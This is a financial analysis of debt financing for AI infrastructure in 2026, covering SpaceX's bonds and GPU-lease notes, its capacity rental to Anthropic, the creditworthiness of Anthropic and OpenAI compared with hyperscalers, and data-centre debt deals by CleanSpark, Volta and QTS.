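According to ThePrint's *Elon Musk’s X and xAI to repay $17.5 billion debt in full* (2026), repaying xAI's $3 billion of notes early cost 117 cents on the dollar, a premium of about $510 million. Investors who had paid face value earned roughly 25 per cent in about eight months, including interest. SpaceX later paid 5.35 per cent on its own five-year bonds. At that rate, interest on $3 billion is about $215 million a year lower than it was on xAI's notes, enough to recover the premium in less than two and a half years.

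In June SpaceX raised about $86 billion in its IPO. Days later Moody's rated the company Baa1, Fitch BBB+ and S&P BBB, all investment grade with stable outlooks, according to Reuters. SpaceX then sold $25 billion of bonds with maturities of five to 30 years.

| Debt | Date | Amount | Interest or yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's secured notes | June 2025 | $3 billion | 12.5% |
| SpaceX's bridge loan | by March 2026 | $20 billion | 4.58% |
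| SpaceX's bonds | June 2026 | $25 billion | 5.35% to 6.65% |
| Chip-lease notes, A2 | November 2026 | $4.37 billion | 7.67% |
| Chip-lease notes, A3 | November 2026 | about $25.2 billion | 8.26% |

The merger accounts for only part of the fall from 12.5 per cent. SpaceX also had income from its Starlink satellite internet service and more than $100 billion in cash after the IPO.

The merger also made SpaceX a riskier borrower. According to Axios' *After $86 billion IPO, SpaceX to borrow $20 billion* (2026), S&P said the AI building programme held down SpaceX's credit rating. SpaceX spent $14.1 billion more than it brought in during 2025, including capital spending, and an analyst at KeyBanc expected a shortfall of $28 billion in 2026. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reported that S&P expects the company to keep burning cash until 2030 and to have $132 billion of debt in 2028, up from almost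 none after subtracting its cash.

### Whether the rating opened the market

The ratings helped SpaceX borrow far more than xAI could have. Investors had placed $73 billion of orders for SpaceX's June bonds by the time the company set their price. A year earlier, xAI had to offer investors better terms to sell $5 billion of debt.

SpaceX's ten-year bonds paid 1.4 percentage points more than Treasuries, and about 0.4 points more than similarly rated debt, according to Treasury & Risk (2026). Investors ordered just under three times the amount on sale, compared with an average of about four times for investment-grade deals that year. Demand was strongest for the five-year bonds, which suggests that investors worried about how much SpaceX would borrow later. A fund manager told the magazine that shareholders would benefit from the company's upside but bondholders would not.

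Within two days of the sale, investors in SpaceX's bonds had lost about $305 million relative to Treasuries, according to Alliance News' *SpaceX bond sale weakens as traders 'scratching heads' over valuation* (2026). The loss was 1.2 per cent of the amount sold, equivalent to a rise in spread of roughly 0.15 to 0.2 percentage points. In September, 鲍 reported, citing the Financial Times, that the bonds still traded at clearly wider spreads than their ratings implied.

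The losses raised the cost of SpaceX's next large borrowing. In November an SPV called Saturn Funding Trust, managed by an Apollo affiliate, arranged about $44 billion of debt to buy Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and lease them to SpaceX for about five years. 财联社's *华尔街官宣迄今最大GPU租赁融资，就算是SpaceX也得支付“AI溢价”* (2026) reports that the largest part, the A3 notes, yielded 8.26 per cent, 2.31 percentage points above the average investment-grade bond that day. The A2 notes, due in 2031, paid 2.9 points above Treasuries, about twice the spread on SpaceX's ten-year bonds in June. An analyst at the research firm CreditSights said that some clients doubted the new deal because they had lost money on the June bonds, and that the wider spread was meant to win over more traditional investors.

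SpaceX must pay the rent whatever happens to the chips, and the rating agency KBRA says the rent should be enough to repay the debt in full. Lenders therefore need to sell the chips only if SpaceX defaults. The notes still yielded considerably more than SpaceX's existing unsecured bonds. Investors wanted a higher yield for taking on a very large amount of an unfamiliar kind of debt, much as they had with Meta's Hyperion. Weak credit cannot explain the gap, because both kinds of debt depend on SpaceX and the notes are also backed by the chips.

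Other borrowers were also paying more by then. But CoreWeave, even with its own rating below investment grade, paid a little under 7.5 per cent on a December loan backed by Meta's contract, less than SpaceX paid on either set of notes. Hoffman (2026), in *SpaceX looks to $40 billion debt raise to buy chips*, placed SpaceX between mature companies, such as Google and Meta, and start-ups, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which fits these prices.

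The ratings seem to have let SpaceX raise very large sums. Apollo and Goldman Sachs increased the size of the November deal because of strong demand, and BlackRock, Goldman Sachs Asset Management and accounts advised by KKR committed money as anchor investors, according to Reuters' *Apollo, Goldman lead $44 billion SpaceX GPU debt financing* (2026). But SpaceX had to offer investors yields closer to those on junk bonds.

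According to 财联社, the structure aims to keep the trust's borrowing off SpaceX's balance sheet and protect its credit rating. The benefit may be small, because SpaceX must record the rent it owes as a liability once the leases begin. That rent repays the trust's whole debt, so the liability should be close to the amount the trust has borrowed.

### Renting capacity to Anthropic

xAI built its Colossus sites to train its own models. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent part of them to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with lower payments in the first two months. The prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), said that either company could end the agreements on 90 days' notice.

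Anthropic and SpaceX have since agreed to more, and *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts their two agreements at a total of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity. Either company can give notice after an initial period in each agreement, and could end the first by early April 2027 and the second by the end of May.

SpaceX's quarterly reports identify its largest customer only as "Customer B", but Bloomberg reported in October that it is Anthropic. Anthropic reported in a filing that its short-term computing cost $5.0 billion in the third quarter, almost exactly matching Customer B's payments.

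| SpaceX in 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $7.8 billion | about $14.6 billion |
| Customer B's share | 19.5% | 34.5% |
| Revenue from Customer B | about $1.5 billion | $5.03 billion |
| Revenue from everyone else | about $6.3 billion | about $9.5 billion |

Customer B accounted for about half of the growth between the two quarters. In October Musk wrote that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies without substantial revenue from sources other than AI data centres. SpaceX has such revenue, but a growing share of its sales comes from one AI company.

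### What 90 days' notice is worth to lenders

On the strong tenant's terms in the earlier example (6 per cent interest and a coverage ratio of 1.25), each $1 billion a year of cash from a contract would support the following debt.

| Length of the customer's commitment | Debt per $1 billion a year |
|---|---|
| Five years | about $3.4 billion |
| Three years | about $2.1 billion |
| 90 days | about $0.2 billion |

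The notice clause therefore cuts the amount a lender could safely advance against a three-year contract by about 90%. This helps explain why SpaceX borrows on its own credit, while CoreWeave borrows against its customers' contracts.

At $1.25 billion a month, the first Anthropic agreement alone would bring SpaceX nearly $45 billion over three years. Rallies' *SpaceX Secures Baa1, BBB+ and BBB Ratings, Unlocks Cheaper Debt* reports that the rating agencies cited $75 billion of computing agreements with Anthropic and Google as a source of better cash flow. But SpaceX counted only $14.1 billion of contracted sales from the cloud agreements it signed in the second quarter (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Most of the difference is presumably revenue that SpaceX would lose if the customers cancelled, which they could still do.

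The agreements can still help SpaceX's lenders while they are in force. If SpaceX repaid $44 billion of chip-lease debt in equal instalments over five years at about 8.2 per cent, it would pay about $11 billion a year. At full delivery, Anthropic would pay SpaceX about $37 billion a year before running costs. But once Anthropic gave notice, SpaceX could count on only about $9 billion more, which is less than a year's instalments. The new leases should begin in the first half of 2027, around the time Anthropic gains the right to leave.

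Anthropic says that short-term computing costs significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts, and that it plans to replace its short-term computing with multi-year capacity. Cape Fear Advisors expect that Anthropic would drop the SpaceX agreements first. But much of Anthropic's future capacity depends on other companies' financing, sites or permits, and delays could force it to keep renting from SpaceX.

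If Anthropic left, SpaceX could use the chips for Grok or look for another customer. While computing is scarce, a new customer might pay as much or more, and SpaceX also has the right to give notice, so it could take a better offer. In a slump, when Anthropic could leave most easily, SpaceX would have the most trouble replacing it and would still owe rent every quarter on the chips it leases.

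## The credit of Anthropic and OpenAI beside the hyperscalers

The three large rating agencies gave SpaceX investment-grade ratings within days of its IPO. Anthropic raised more than SpaceX did when it went public in November 2026, yet bond investors expect the agencies to rate its debt as junk. OpenAI has no rating and has postponed its IPO to 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI have each promised their suppliers many times their yearly revenue, so their credit matters to anyone who lends against those promises.

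### The firms side by side

In the table, the figures for Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta come from their annual results for 2025 (Microsoft's year ended in June), and their ratings are S&P's at the start of 2026. Oracle's figures are for the year to May 2026, and the table includes it to show the lowest investment-grade rating. OpenAI is private and publishes no accounts, so its figures come from press reports.

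| Billions of dollars | Rating | Revenue | Operating profit | Free cash flow | Cash and securities | Debt | Commitments not on the balance sheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | AAA | 282 | 129 | 72 | 95 | 43 | in group total |
| Alphabet | AA+ | 403 | 129 | 73 | 127 | 47 | in group total |
| Amazon | AA | 717 | 80 | 11 | 123 | 66 | in group total |
| Meta | AA- | 201 | 83 | 44 | 82 | 59 | in group total |
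| Oracle | BBB- | – | – | –24 | 32 | 130 | 260 (leases) |
| Anthropic, January to September 2026 | BB+ (KBRA only) | 33 | –1.3 | 6.6, before capex | 132 (June) | none (June) | 901 |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | none | 10 | –13.5 | –45 (forecast for all of 2026) | – | none (March) | about 665 (March) |

The group total is the $660 billion of leases that, on Moody's estimate, the hyperscalers keep off their balance sheets.

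Profit explains the ratings much better than cash does. At the end of June, Anthropic had more cash than any non-bank company except Google and Berkshire Hathaway, according to Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*. But each of the four highly rated companies earned enough in one year to repay all its debt, and each earned it from businesses that existed long before the AI boom.

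The labs' commitments are also far larger relative to their revenue. Anthropic's commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate, and OpenAI's equal about 17 years. The hyperscalers' leases, including those already on their balance sheets, equal about seven months of the four companies' revenue. This comparison leaves out the hyperscalers' promises to buy equipment and services, but those purchases would have to be enormous to close the gap.

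The hyperscalers' free cash flow has probably worsened since 2025, because analysts expect capex to use up their operating cash flow from 2026 to 2028. KBRA's *AI Credit* puts the capex of seven large technology companies, including Nvidia and Broadcom, at $574 billion through June 2026, up from $243 billion at the end of 2024. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta account for about 89 per cent of it. KBRA considers the growth in off-balance-sheet commitments increasingly important to these companies' credit.

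### Hyperscalers' bonds and the cost of insuring them

Hyperscalers sold more than $100 billion of bonds in 2025, mostly with maturities of over five years, according to BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026). They sold most of these bonds within about three months. Oracle sold $18 billion in September, Meta $30 billion in October, and Alphabet about $25 billion and Amazon $15 billion in November.

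The hyperscalers kept borrowing in 2026. Oracle sold another $25 billion of debt, and Meta sold $25 billion in April and sought at least $20 billion more in November. If Meta has repaid nothing in the meantime, its long-term debt now exceeds $100 billion. In June, Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI building programme, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

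The cost of insuring this debt has risen too. BIS found that credit default swap fees had risen most for lower-rated hyperscalers, and attributed the rise to the volume of new debt and doubts about whether the projects will pay off. In the summer of 2026 the yearly fee was more than 2 per cent for Oracle and about 0.8 per cent for its large rivals.

If investors expected to lose 60 per cent of their money in a default, a fee of 0.8 per cent would imply a default probability of at most 1.3 per cent a year. Companies rated AA have defaulted far less often than that. Most of the fee must therefore pay for something else, such as the risk of holding a lot of debt from a few companies that the same slump would hurt.

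Neither lab has public bonds that investors could insure against default. The nearest equivalent to the price of such insurance is the spread of roughly 4.25 percentage points on the junior chip notes that Broadcom does not support. The notes' junior rank explains some of that spread, but the prices follow the same order as the ratings.

### Anthropic's search for a rating

KBRA gave Anthropic its only known rating, a BB+ with a stable outlook, in June 2026, before the sale of those chip notes. The rating stayed private until the Financial Times obtained documents about it in October. *Anthropic信用评级曝光* (许, 2026) reports that KBRA had limited information. It received figures for revenue and adjusted operating income, including an annualised figure for the first quarter, and Anthropic's own forecast for the second, but not free cash flow or EBITDA. Its analysts had to estimate those two measures,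 and they used a "risk score" in place of a full financial model. KBRA also lacked the detailed terms of the notes through which Anthropic may borrow up to $42 billion from Broadcom.

Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was nearly $11.6 billion, above the $10.9 billion it had told KBRA to expect. But one good quarter is weak evidence that the company can meet payments due in the 2030s, and KBRA's rating is best read as a first estimate.

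KBRA is much smaller than S&P, Moody's and Fitch, whose ratings most bond funds and indexes follow. *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs* (Rao, 2026) reported that in September bankers for Anthropic and OpenAI were pressing the three larger agencies to rate both companies investment grade soon after their IPOs.

Expectations then fell. In October Blackstone, which had earlier expected Anthropic to get an investment-grade rating, told investors that it could get a high-yield one, according to EconoTimes' *FT* (2026). Blackstone's lower forecast deserves some weight because, as both a lender and a shareholder, it would benefit from a strong rating. After the IPO, managers of large bond funds told the Wall Street Journal that they expected a rating in the BB range. Radar Digital's *Anthropic debt could receive junk rating, Wall Street predicts* (2026) reported that none of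 the three large agencies had published a rating by 23 November.

A junk rating would raise Anthropic's borrowing costs, but it could probably afford the increase. CoreWeave paid 2.25 percentage points more on a loan backed by contracts with customers below investment grade than on one backed by its contract with Meta. The same difference on $100 billion of debt would add $2.25 billion a year in interest, or about 3 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue in the third quarter.

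Finding enough lenders could be harder. Radar Digital puts the market for investment-grade corporate bonds at $8.6 trillion. The US high-yield market is roughly $1.5 trillion, so $100 billion in bonds from one company would be about 7 per cent of it, more than many funds would want to hold from a single borrower. Anthropic's credit line also has guarantees and restrictions that can end once two of the three large agencies rate the company investment grade.

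### Anthropic's cash and debt

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Anthropic had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The loss included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations by employees and others. Without those charges, Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, even after paying high prices for short-term computing.

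Its operating cash flow is also positive. The research firm Sacra reports an inflow of $6.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, compared with an outflow of $2 billion a year earlier.

Anthropic nevertheless reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year. Nearly all of it came from notes that Amazon can convert into a fixed number of Anthropic shares. Anthropic records the notes at their current value, so it reports a loss when its shares rise in value. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) explains that Amazon lent only $6.2 billion, at a conversion price of about $3.37 a share. Some of the notes converted at the IPO, and about $5.2 billion of principal remains. A lender can largely ignore the loss, because Anthropic would have to repay that principal in cash only if Amazon had not converted by maturity. That is unlikely, since the shares were worth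 about 25 times the conversion price at the IPO.

Apart from those notes, Anthropic had no debt at the end of June. Its debt could grow quickly if it uses Broadcom's money. The Broadcom notes charge 9 per cent interest that compounds instead of being paid in cash, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). If Anthropic borrowed the full $42 billion at once and paid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion.

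Rijo also reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. Anthropic might not receive that money if its revenue fell short, which is when lenders would most want it to have the funding.

The IPO has made Anthropic less dependent on such promises. In September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. In November the public offering raised $81.3 billion, and seven suppliers bought another $26 billion of shares. Radar Digital puts the total at $119.5 billion, which appears to include extra shares that the banks had an option to buy. Some of the money went to the banks as a fee and to existing shareholders, who sold a small part of the public offering. Even without the extra shares, Anthropic would have had about $250 billion in cash and available credit, less whatever it had spent since September.

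### Nearly $901 billion of commitments

Anthropic's final prospectus lists $900.9 billion of commitments, almost all for computing and infrastructure. The main figures changed between the 2 November version and the final one.

| Anthropic's commitments | 2 November | Final prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $895.4 billion | $900.9 billion |
| Due within a year of September 2026 | $69.8 billion | $70.7 billion |
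| Conditional, or open to termination | $213.8 billion | $186.2 billion |
| The rest | $681.6 billion | $714.7 billion |

The total rose by less than 1 per cent, but the part without such conditions or termination rights rose by $33 billion, presumably because some suppliers had met their conditions or a right to terminate had lapsed.

The largest commitments include about $125 billion of rent for Broadcom's chips, $121.3 billion to Google's cloud business and at least $47.2 billion to Microsoft through June 2033. Together they make up nearly a third of the total.

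Anthropic can't cancel the conditional part at will. Cape Fear Advisors quote the prospectus as saying that some of these arrangements depend on a supplier's ability to secure financing, buildings or permits. For example, Nscale, which rents out AI computing capacity, must use its best efforts to find financing, and $34.9 billion of the commitment to Lambda, a similar company, ends if Lambda fails to get a lease on its site. In the November version, only $4.3 billion of the conditional amount was due within a year, so these conditions can do little to reduce what Anthropic owes in the short run.

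The conditions also depend partly on Anthropic's own credit. If lenders doubt Anthropic's promises, suppliers will find it harder to borrow against them. Anthropic would then owe less, but it would also have less computing to sell.

The prospectus spreads the $900 billion over much longer than the two years described by a fund manager quoted in the Wall Street Journal, with $451.6 billion due through the end of 2030 and nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045. The $70.7 billion due in the first year is still demanding, at slightly more than four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

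A rough calculation shows how long Anthropic could keep paying if growth stopped. Suppose it starts with $250 billion, and the $451.6 billion includes the first year's payments. Spread evenly, the remaining payments come to about $117 billion a year from October 2027. Anthropic's third-quarter results imply other cash costs of about $4.5 billion a quarter, or $18 billion a year.

| Quarterly revenue from October 2026 | Year to September 2027 | Each year after that, to the end of 2030 | Result |
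|---|---|---|---|
| $8.5 billion (half the third-quarter level) | short by $55 billion | short by $101 billion | the money runs out in 2029 |
| $17 billion (no growth) | short by $21 billion | short by $68 billion | about $10 billion is left at the end of 2030 |
| $34 billion (double) | surplus of $47 billion | roughly break-even | the cash pile grows |

This calculation leaves out tax, interest and short-term computing that Anthropic has not yet committed to buy. It also assumes that Anthropic pays every conditional commitment and cuts no other costs. Given those limits, the result is reassuring for anyone lending for three or four years, because Anthropic could meet its commitments to the end of 2030 without growing.

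Lenders with longer loans have more reason to worry, because in the no-growth case Anthropic would enter 2031 with almost no money and still have about $449 billion of commitments.

Growth would have to slow very sharply for this to happen. Cape Fear Advisors project revenue of $81.7 billion for the year to September 2027 if growth keeps slowing, which is 20 per cent above the no-growth case, and $193.6 billion if growth continues at the third quarter's pace.

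### OpenAI's losses and its small balance sheet

OpenAI's position is weaker because it depends on new money to pay its bills. Its revenue grew by nearly half in the third quarter of 2026, to $10 billion, but its adjusted operating loss also grew, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. Including $2.6 billion of pay in shares, the loss was $13.5 billion. On adjusted figures, OpenAI lost $1.09 for each dollar of revenue, down from $1.50 in the previous quarter, while Anthropic made 15 cents.

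OpenAI's balance sheet looks much stronger than its income. At the end of March 2026 it had no debt and less than $750 million of lease liabilities, and its capex for the quarter was only $46 million, according to *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026). It had also signed about $665 billion of purchase commitments, mostly for computing from Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and others.

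Accounting rules explain the contrast. A company that borrows to buy chips records the debt straight away, but one that signs a long contract for computing services generally records each payment only as it receives the service. The suppliers take on the debt, and OpenAI's promise to pay them appears only in the notes to its accounts. That promise still matters to a future bondholder, because if OpenAI went bankrupt, suppliers' claims for broken contracts would generally rank equally with unsecured bonds.

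OpenAI has told investors to expect revenue of $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027. Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) cites a report by The Information that the company could use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. On these figures, its cash spending would rise from about $80 billion to about $145 billion. If revenue only doubled in 2027, to $70 billion, and spending still reached $145 billion, OpenAI would need $75 billion of outside money that year instead of $40 billion.

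OpenAI's revenue forecast is hard to rely on. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) says that in October the company reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before. A rating agency would probably treat OpenAI's other projections with more caution after this correction.

Investors have become harder to persuade. In September OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It later cut the target to at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, and had secured about $11 billion by early December (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*, citing the Financial Times). At the rate OpenAI is using cash in 2026, $11 billion would last about three months. One financial adviser said that none of their wealthy clients wanted to take part. OpenAI has also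 delayed its IPO, the share sale that could raise the most money, until the first half of 2027.

Investors committed $122 billion to OpenAI in March. If all of it arrives, it will more than cover the cash OpenAI expects to use in 2026 and 2027. OpenAI also says that its annualised revenue grew by more than 70 per cent in the third quarter and that it has nearly 100 million paying customers. But Oracle alone is counting on an average of about $60 billion a year from OpenAI, well above OpenAI's expected revenue for 2026. Lenders who rely on Oracle's contract with OpenAI therefore need OpenAI to raise more money or grow very fast.

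### Why a trillion-dollar share value is not enough

Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion at its IPO price, or $1.5 trillion counting shares it may have to issue later, yet it might have a junk rating.

A share price reflects an average over many possible futures. If a company has a one-in-five chance of being worth $6 trillion and is otherwise worth very little, its shares could reasonably be worth $1.2 trillion today. Shareholders might accept that risk, but a lender would earn only interest if the company succeeded and would lose much of its money if the company failed.

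The economist Robert Merton turned this idea into a formula in 1974. In his model, a company defaults if its assets are worth less than its debts when the debts fall due. If the assets are not expected to grow, the probability of default is

P = N(−d), where d = [ln(V ÷ D) − σ²T ÷ 2] ÷ (σ√T)

V is the value of the assets today, D is the debt, T is the number of years until the debt is due, and σ measures how much the assets' value swings in a year. N is the standard normal distribution, which converts d into a probability. Suppose a company has assets worth $1.5 trillion and must repay $450 billion in four years.

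| Yearly swings in the value of the assets (σ) | Probability of default over four years |
|---|---|
| 25% | about 1.6% |
| 40% | about 13% |
| 60% | about 34% |

The company's value is more than three times its debt in every row, but the risk to its lenders is about 20 times higher in the riskiest row than in the safest. The model is crude and overstates the danger for a company whose assets are likely to grow, but it shows why an agency cares how stable a company's value is as well as how large. A business that sells software to the same customers every year belongs nearer the top of the table than an AI lab.

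High share values help lenders when a company can sell shares for cash, as Anthropic did in November. That ability can disappear quickly. Anthropic's shares fell 8.5 per cent on their second day of trading, losing more than $90 billion in value, which was more than the public had paid for new shares that week. In December, OpenAI was struggling to sell shares worth 1.6 per cent of its valuation.

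Some of the demand for Anthropic's shares also came from companies that want it to keep spending. Google and Nvidia bought $10 billion each in the supplier sale, and AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and the chip manufacturer TSMC bought the rest. These suppliers might be less willing to invest again if a fall in demand for AI left Anthropic needing help.

### The arguments over investment grade

The bankers advising Anthropic and OpenAI have told the rating agencies that fast growth, large cash reserves and strong demand outweigh the pace of technical change and the heavy spending, according to 钛媒体's *投行争相游说国际评级机构，助力Anthropic与OpenAI争取“投资级”高信用评级*. Anthropic's record supports their argument. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that by the end of June the company had raised about $141 billion in total and still had about $131 billion. It had built a business with tens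 of billions of dollars in annual revenue while using about $10 billion of investors' money, which is less than OpenAI now uses in three months.

SpaceX's investment-grade ratings are a useful precedent, because S&P expects the company to burn cash until 2030. Oracle is also investment grade, despite its debts. Anthropic has far more cash than Oracle, almost no debt and positive operating cash flow, so it looks like the safer borrower on conventional ratios.

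However, SpaceX earns money from satellites and rockets, and Oracle from databases that companies rarely replace, while Anthropic sells one kind of product. It is five years old and has reported an operating profit in one quarter. No agency has seen how its revenue behaves in a recession or after a competitor releases a much better model.

Anthropic experienced a small example of the second risk in the third quarter, when its quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144 per cent to 47 per cent. Mowshowitz attributes some of the slowdown to a period when its models compared less well with rivals'. Business customers can often switch to another AI model within weeks, while Anthropic's contracts with its suppliers run for years. Anthropic also estimates that 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months, about $2 billion, came from customers who had broken its usage rules, and it could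 lose that business by enforcing them.

Agencies also have to compare how long the commitments last with how long this record is. Anthropic can probably pay what it owes through 2030, but repaying a ten-year bond would depend on revenue from products that do not exist yet. Williams argues that annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars for the spending to pay off.

This evidence fits a rating for Anthropic near the border between junk and investment grade, and a BB+ might prove too low if its growth continues for another year. The bankers' case for OpenAI is much weaker because the company has neither positive cash flow nor a recent share sale that went smoothly. TeraWulf expects Anthropic to have a strong investment-grade rating in 2028, which should also be the first year in which Anthropic's existing commitments cost it more than $100 billion.

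## Debt sales that met resistance in autumn 2026

In October 2026, a start-up called Volta was trying to borrow about $5 billion to supply computing to Anthropic, which went public a month later. DiMauro and Hoffman (2026), in *Volta’s $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check*, reported high interest rates and a provision tied to a credit rating, and took both as signs that lenders were nervous. Two other borrowers struggled to get the terms they wanted that autumn. CleanSpark paid a junk-bond yield on debt to build a data centre for Meta, and QTS, Blackstone's data-centre company, cut a planned debt sale by about 60 per cent.

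| | CleanSpark | Volta | QTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 18 September | mid-October | 13 November |
| Amount | $2.276 billion | about $5 billion sought | about $800 million sought, $300 million planned after the cut |
| Tenant or customer | Meta | Anthropic | large technology companies |
| Price | 8.25% yield | high interest, with a rating provision | 2.45 points above benchmarks on the notes |
| Result | sold, with orders of about $10 billion | still looking for lenders | $100 million of notes sold, $200 million bank loan to follow |

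### What CleanSpark's yield paid for

CleanSpark, a bitcoin miner that now develops data centres, announced that a wholly owned subsidiary would issue notes with a senior claim on collateral (CleanSpark, 2026). They were the first junk bonds linked to Meta, according to 东方财富网's *Meta关联数据中心垃圾债因需求火爆而溢价发行* (2026). Investors paid 98.5 cents on the dollar for the five-year notes. At that price, the yield of 8.25 per cent implies an interest rate of about 7.875 per cent. The discount alone cost CleanSpark about $34 million.

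The Information described CleanSpark's terms as big concessions and said bond markets were getting tough for lower-rated borrowers. That is consistent with investors ordering more than four times the amount on sale, because CleanSpark was offering a high rate of 8.25 per cent and many investors would have wanted fewer notes at 7 per cent.

| Debt | Tenant | Credit quality of the debt | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
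| Meta's own five-year notes, November 2026 | – | AA- | 5.85% |
| QTS's five-year bonds, August 2026 | Microsoft | investment grade | 7.23% |
| CleanSpark's five-year notes, September 2026 | Meta | junk | 8.25% |

CleanSpark's notes yielded 2.4 percentage points more than Meta's own notes, a difference of about $55 million a year on $2.276 billion. The risk that Meta stops paying explains little of this gap, because the yield on Meta's notes already reflects that risk.

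The QTS bonds help to separate the causes of the gap. QTS sold $3.9 billion of bonds to build a data centre linked to Microsoft in Georgia, according to 鲍 in *科技基建融资代价高昂，黑石QTS以垃圾债利率发行投资级债券，认购达六倍*. CleanSpark paid about one percentage point more than QTS for debt of the same length, also for a site with a highly rated tenant. Microsoft's better rating accounts for some of that point, but most of it probably reflects the developers and their leases. QTS has run data centres for over 20 years, while CleanSpark is new to the business. The other 1.4 points, which QTS also paid, presumably cover construction risk, an unfamiliar kind of bond and the large supply of similar debt. This split is rough because the yields come from different months.

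A strong tenant does not guarantee a good rating for the bond. Clifford Chance's *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026) sorts recent deals by how fully the tenant's credit supports the bonds. Some bonds' ratings follow the tenant's, while others are rated at least one notch lower because of structural risks but remain investment grade. Bonds are rated junk when the hyperscaler's support starts late or is missing. The law firm argues that the lease largely fixes the achievable rating at signing, and that one agency may cap a rating because of a provision that another considers harmless.

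CleanSpark's notes seem to belong in the junk group because Meta's support starts late. Interest on them is about $15 million a month, so if the site opened six months late and Meta owed no rent until then, CleanSpark would need to find about another $90 million. At Hyperion, where Meta is also the tenant, Meta took on most of the risk of delay itself, which let Beignet's bonds get an A+ rating.

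Market conditions also mattered. In June, Applied Digital, another data-centre developer, paid 7 per cent on bonds for a site let to CoreWeave, down from 10 per cent on earlier debt, according to The Next Web. CleanSpark paid 1.25 points more three months later, despite having a far stronger tenant. But June was an unusually good month for such borrowers. In April, Core Scientific, a similar developer, sold notes with an interest rate of 7.75 per cent at 99.25 cents on the dollar, a yield of about 7.9 per cent, according to Cooley's *Core Scientific Prices $3.3 Billion Senior Secured Notes Offering* (2026). CleanSpark paid only about a third of a point more than that.

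### Volta's contract with Anthropic

Apart from its customer, Volta has much less to offer lenders than CleanSpark. It was seven months old when it signed with Anthropic and had raised $300 million at a valuation of $2.4 billion, according to Park's *Anthropic Locks In $10B European Compute Bet With a Seven-Month-Old Startup*. A $5 billion debt would be about 17 times what its investors had put in.

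Anthropic agreed to buy $10 billion of computing over six years, or about $1.7 billion a year. Some of it will come from a site at Tydal in Norway that Volta is leasing from the bitcoin miner Bitdeer. The Energy Mag's *Anthropic Deal Underpins Bitdeer’s $4.7 Billion Norway AI Lease* puts the total rent at $4.7 billion. The site has 121 megawatts and the lease runs for 16 years, according to *JPMorgan leads a $5B debt package for Volta's AI data centre buildout* (Stanciuc, 2026). At the equipment costs that Van Nieuwerburgh and Foxconn give, 121 megawatts would need roughly $4 billion of machines, so some of Volta's $5 billion debt package was probably for other sites.

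The lease runs ten years longer than Anthropic's contract. If both start at the same time and the rent stays the same each year, Volta will owe Bitdeer about $2.9 billion for years in which it has no signed customer. Oracle has the same mismatch with its landlords on a much larger scale, but Volta has no other business to help cover the rent.

Lenders could avoid most of that risk by asking for full repayment within six years, but repaying $5 billion in six equal annual instalments would take about $1.15 billion a year at an assumed interest rate of 10 per cent. The rent at Tydal takes another $0.3 billion a year. Even if all of Anthropic's payments were available to these lenders, the debt service coverage ratio would be at most 1.2, before Volta paid for electricity, staff or other sites. Lenders accepted a similar ratio at Hyperion, where Meta was the tenant.

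JPMorgan also provided a $1.3 billion standby letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay if a party to a contract does not. If it covers Anthropic's payments to Volta, it would replace about nine months of them. That would give Volta time to find a new customer, but the money would repay only about a quarter of the debt.

### How a rating provision works

The interest rate on many loans, including Oracle's credit line, rises when the borrower's credit rating falls. A new company like Volta has little credit history for an agency to rate, so the relevant rating for its loan is presumably Anthropic's. The three largest agencies had not yet rated Anthropic in October.

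Suppose lenders want 9 per cent interest if Anthropic gets an investment-grade rating and 11 per cent if it gets a junk rating, and they think the two are equally likely. They could charge a fixed 10 per cent or let the rate depend on the rating.

| Anthropic's rating | Yearly interest at a fixed 10% | Yearly interest with the provision | Who gains from the provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment grade | $500 million | $450 million | Volta |
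| Junk | $500 million | $550 million | the lenders |

Lenders expect the same income from a loan with the provision as from one at a fixed 10 per cent. But if Volta thinks Anthropic has a 70 per cent chance of an investment-grade rating, it expects to pay 9.6 per cent with the provision and will prefer that to the fixed rate. The two sides can then agree on a loan even if they disagree about how likely Anthropic is to get the rating.

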